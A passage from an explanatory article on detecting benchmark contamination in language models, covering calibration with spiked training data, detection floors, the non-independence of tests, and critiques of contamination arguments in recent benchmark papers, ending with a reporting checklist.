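| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (new) | 16.0% | Not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (new) | 23.3% | Not tested | 22.2% |

Accuracy on the seen questions fell by 17 to 18 points when the numbers changed, while accuracy on the new ones stayed almost the same. More than half of the advantage remained after paraphrasing.

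A model may have seen an item in training and still work out the answer. DeepSeek-Math solved a fifth of the altered MATH questions, so it could probably have solved some of the originals without having seen them. To fill in the "retrieval" column, an evaluator needs items that a model gets right because of exposure. Pairs of models can help identify these. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Hubble models, which come in pairs where only one model trained on extra test items. If that model answers an item correctly and the other doesn't, exposure probably made the difference, although the two sometimes disagree by chance.

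Wei and colleagues propose that developers "spike" their training data by inserting randomly chosen test items a known number of times. Random choice matters because leaked items may otherwise be easier or harder than the rest. The researchers measured how predictable each text was to the model, and used the spiked items to convert that score into a probability that the model had seen the text in training. About ten spiked items were enough.

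The underlying signal was weak for light exposure. When the model had seen one copy of an MMLU item, the best of the four standard scores ranked it above an unseen item 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 79% for 16 copies and 100% for 64 or more. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a detection floor, the smallest number of copies that a test can reliably detect, because a negative result at one level of exposure is not evidence about another.

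Wei and colleagues inserted only exact copies, and calibration on copies may not carry over to summaries. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained a model on four copies of each of a set of reading-comprehension items, in different forms. They measured the gap between the model's scores for exposed and unexposed items, then subtracted the gap found in a model trained without the added items. The remaining gap, in standardised units, was 1.01 for exact text, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for text with shuffled words. When the model had seen only the answers or their rationales, there was no detectable gap (−0.01). The model had only 160 million weights, so these values won't apply to a frontier model. But a newspaper summary also gives the answer without the question, so a test that detects copied items well could miss it completely.

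Some tests have been calibrated on very few examples. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that its test perfectly separated three contaminated programming problems from six clean ones. With so few problems, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, or the false alarm rate as high as 39% (one-sided 95% limits). The cut-off score also comes from the same nine problems, which makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

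### Why the tests are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier results into account. The 0.15 for the variant should therefore be the share of retrieved answers *with a full mechanism match* for which the model also solves the variant. This share is probably higher than the share for all retrieved answers, because a model that has memorised the whole mechanism can apply it to a new case more easily than one that remembers only "fall".

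Suppose the correct figures, given a match, are 0.4 for retrieval and 0.75 for synthesis. The three tests then put retrieval at 52% and synthesis at 48%, instead of 34% and 66%. Counting the same knowledge twice would have doubled the odds of synthesis.

A reasoning trace can also weaken the variant test. When Lan and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, accuracy on the original and altered questions did not differ significantly, even for questions the models had trained on. Under those conditions, a model's success on the variant is hardly evidence that it didn't recall the original answer.

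The remedy is to measure how often the results occur together. Among items that the model demonstrably retrieved, the evaluator calculates the share that show both a mechanism match and a solved variant, and uses it in place of the two separate shares. Shihab and colleagues treat all of a model's outputs on one item as a single observation, because repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. Two graders who read the same trace don't provide independent tests either.

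### A verdict on one answer or a share of many

After three tests, the street-lamp answer had a 66% probability of having been synthesised. If such probabilities are accurate, an evaluator who labelled 100 similar answers "synthesised" would be wrong about roughly 34 of them, but could correctly report that about two-thirds were synthesised.

For a benchmark, it is therefore better to report the share of correct answers that were synthesized. A verdict on one answer makes sense when the evidence is nearly decisive, such as a publication date after the end of training or a detail in the trace that only the source could have supplied. When a single answer is what matters, as with a proof of an open problem, the evaluator should give a probability and state the assumptions it depends on.

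An evaluator can use even a weak test to estimate the share of exposed items by correcting for its error rates, as with a grader of reasoning traces. Suppose a test catches 60% of exposed items, wrongly flags 10% of the others, and flags 30% of a benchmark overall. The exposed share is then (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 40%. About 23% of the unflagged items would also have been exposed, so the lack of a flag would not reliably show that a particular item was unexposed.

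A negative result may only mean that the test was too weak. For a test that compares average scores, Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest exposed share it would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and new items, in standard deviations. With e = 0.5 and m = 500, the smallest share of seen items that the test can detect is about 22%, so a benchmark with 15% seen items would often pass.

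Even this formula overestimates detection rates for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used the number of items it recommended in nine settings that had passed their quality checks, and the tests detected contamination between 1% and 74% of the time instead of 80%. Simulating the actual test on the calibration data gave safer estimates. Existing detectors also make many mistakes. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) found that only 201 of 335 audit results across 25 models were correct, according to Shihab and colleagues.

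Lan and colleagues report a single "contamination confidence" for a whole benchmark. They take the p-value for the drop in accuracy on altered questions and convert it into the largest Bayes factor it could support, 1/(−e·p·ln p), where e here is the constant 2.718. A Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence with contamination divided by its probability without contamination. They then apply Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.5 and a confidence of 71%. With a starting probability of 10%, the same p-value would give only 21%.

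This score can't fall below 0.5, so it can never count as evidence that a benchmark is clean. Lan and colleagues intend it to measure the severity of contamination as well as its likelihood, but the same drop in accuracy produces a smaller p-value on a larger benchmark. A score near 1 therefore means some contamination is likely, but the contaminated share of the benchmark could still be small.

*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) reports what share of a base model's correct answers may be contaminated. The model solved 393 of 491 problems from MATH-500, and the paper classes at most 214 of these answers as possibly contaminated and at least 179 as uncontaminated. These figures appear to come from an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of the benchmark's questions from the first 60% of their text, since 54.6% of 393 is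 about 214. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses this kind of completion test to identify questions a model has seen.

The limits are less firm than "at most" and "at least" suggest. A model is more likely to be right on questions it has memorised, so answers to those questions could make up more than 54.6% of its correct answers. The completion test also misses questions that the model learned in a different wording.

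### Contamination arguments in recent benchmark papers

Developers of new benchmarks often argue that contamination doesn't explain their results. The strength of such an argument depends on how much more likely its evidence would be if the model had not retrieved its answers than if it had.

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three sentences from stories, news articles and Wikipedia entries and had 20 open models fill the gaps. The texts were public, so the researchers compared the responses with the missing sentences using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. Only 1,624 of 1,279,880 responses (0.13%) scored above 0.8.

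The low overlap is good evidence that the models rarely copied the missing sentences almost word for word, but it is little evidence against recall in different words, which would also give a low overlap. Lan and colleagues show how easily a wording test can miss exposure. They gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of each MATH question and compared the closest of 16 continuations with the rest of the text. The average overlap was 0.62 for the original wording and 0.27 for paraphrases, although the model had trained on the underlying questions. Hossain and colleagues conclude only that direct reproduction was not a main cause of their results, and say tests for whether a text was in the training data would give stronger evidence.

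*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks questions about computer science papers, based on exchanges between reviewers and authors. The paper argues that if memorisation were driving the scores, newer models should always do better, but GPT-5.2 scored 65.4 on a combined measure of correctness and completeness, below GPT-5's 68.2.

Memorisation needn't make scores rise with each version, though. If both models had trained on the same papers, both could benefit from recall, and other changes between versions could still lower the newer one's score. Scores also fell from GLM-4.5 to GLM-4.7, but rose between versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. This pattern is about as likely with recall as without it. The test papers date from 2024, which does little to rule out recall by models released in late 2025, and rewriting the questions only makes recall of their exact wording less likely.

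A better reason to discount recall is that the models receive the paper with each question, so they can find the answer by reading. Chen and colleagues could test this by withholding the papers and counting how many questions the models still answer correctly. Even if they answered few, the benchmark would measure how well models understand a supplied text, which is a different skill from synthesising a finding.

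Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a more modest, better-supported claim in *SoundnessBench*. They extracted 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, leaving out the results. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal was methodologically sound. With a standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had rated poorly.

Ho and colleagues argue that a model that remembered the reviews would have rejected more of these proposals, so contamination can't easily explain the failure. That holds for memory of the reviews, but memory of the paper itself could lead a model to approve more proposals, because authors present their methods as successful. Two further checks address this. For proposals from 2026, judged by models with earlier training cutoffs, the rate of wrong approvals was 77.5%, compared with 73.9% for the full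 set. Masking the names of methods changed the rates by only about one point.

The 73.9% is also the paper's average for all its models, so the comparison may not cover the same models on both sides. Some 2026 submissions may also have appeared earlier as preprints, and a model could recognise a proposal without its method's name. Still, the checks make it unlikely that contamination is the main cause of the wrong approvals. Ho and colleagues claim only that the 2026 set has a reduced risk of contamination, which is as much as the evidence supports.

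### A minimum checklist for a report

A report that says how a model reached its correct answers should include at least the following:

1. **Model and dates.** Give the exact model version, its stated training cutoff and any measured one, the date each source finding first became public, and whether the model could search the web.
2. **Exposure.** Say separately whether the training data could have included the result and each link of the mechanism. Enter "unknown" where the audit can't tell.
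3. **Questions and grading.** Give the number of items, the answer format, the score expected from guessing, the number of attempts per item, and whether the graders knew the correct answer.
4. **Test results.** Report the counts for correct answers, full mechanism matches and solved variants, and how often each combination occurred. Include how often the model gave the original answer to a variant.
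5. **Calibration.** Describe the items known to be seen and known to be new, how many there were, and whether the exposure was to copies, paraphrases or summaries. Give the error rates with their margins.
6. **Sensitivity.** State the smallest share of exposed items that the tests could have detected. Without this figure, "no evidence of contamination" has no clear meaning.
7. **Assumptions.** List the starting probabilities and the probability of each result under guessing, retrieval and synthesis. Show how the conclusion changes over a plausible range.
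8. **Conclusion.** Give the estimated shares of guessed, retrieved and synthesised answers, with a margin of error, and say how many answers remain undecided. For a verdict on a single answer, name the evidence that settled it.
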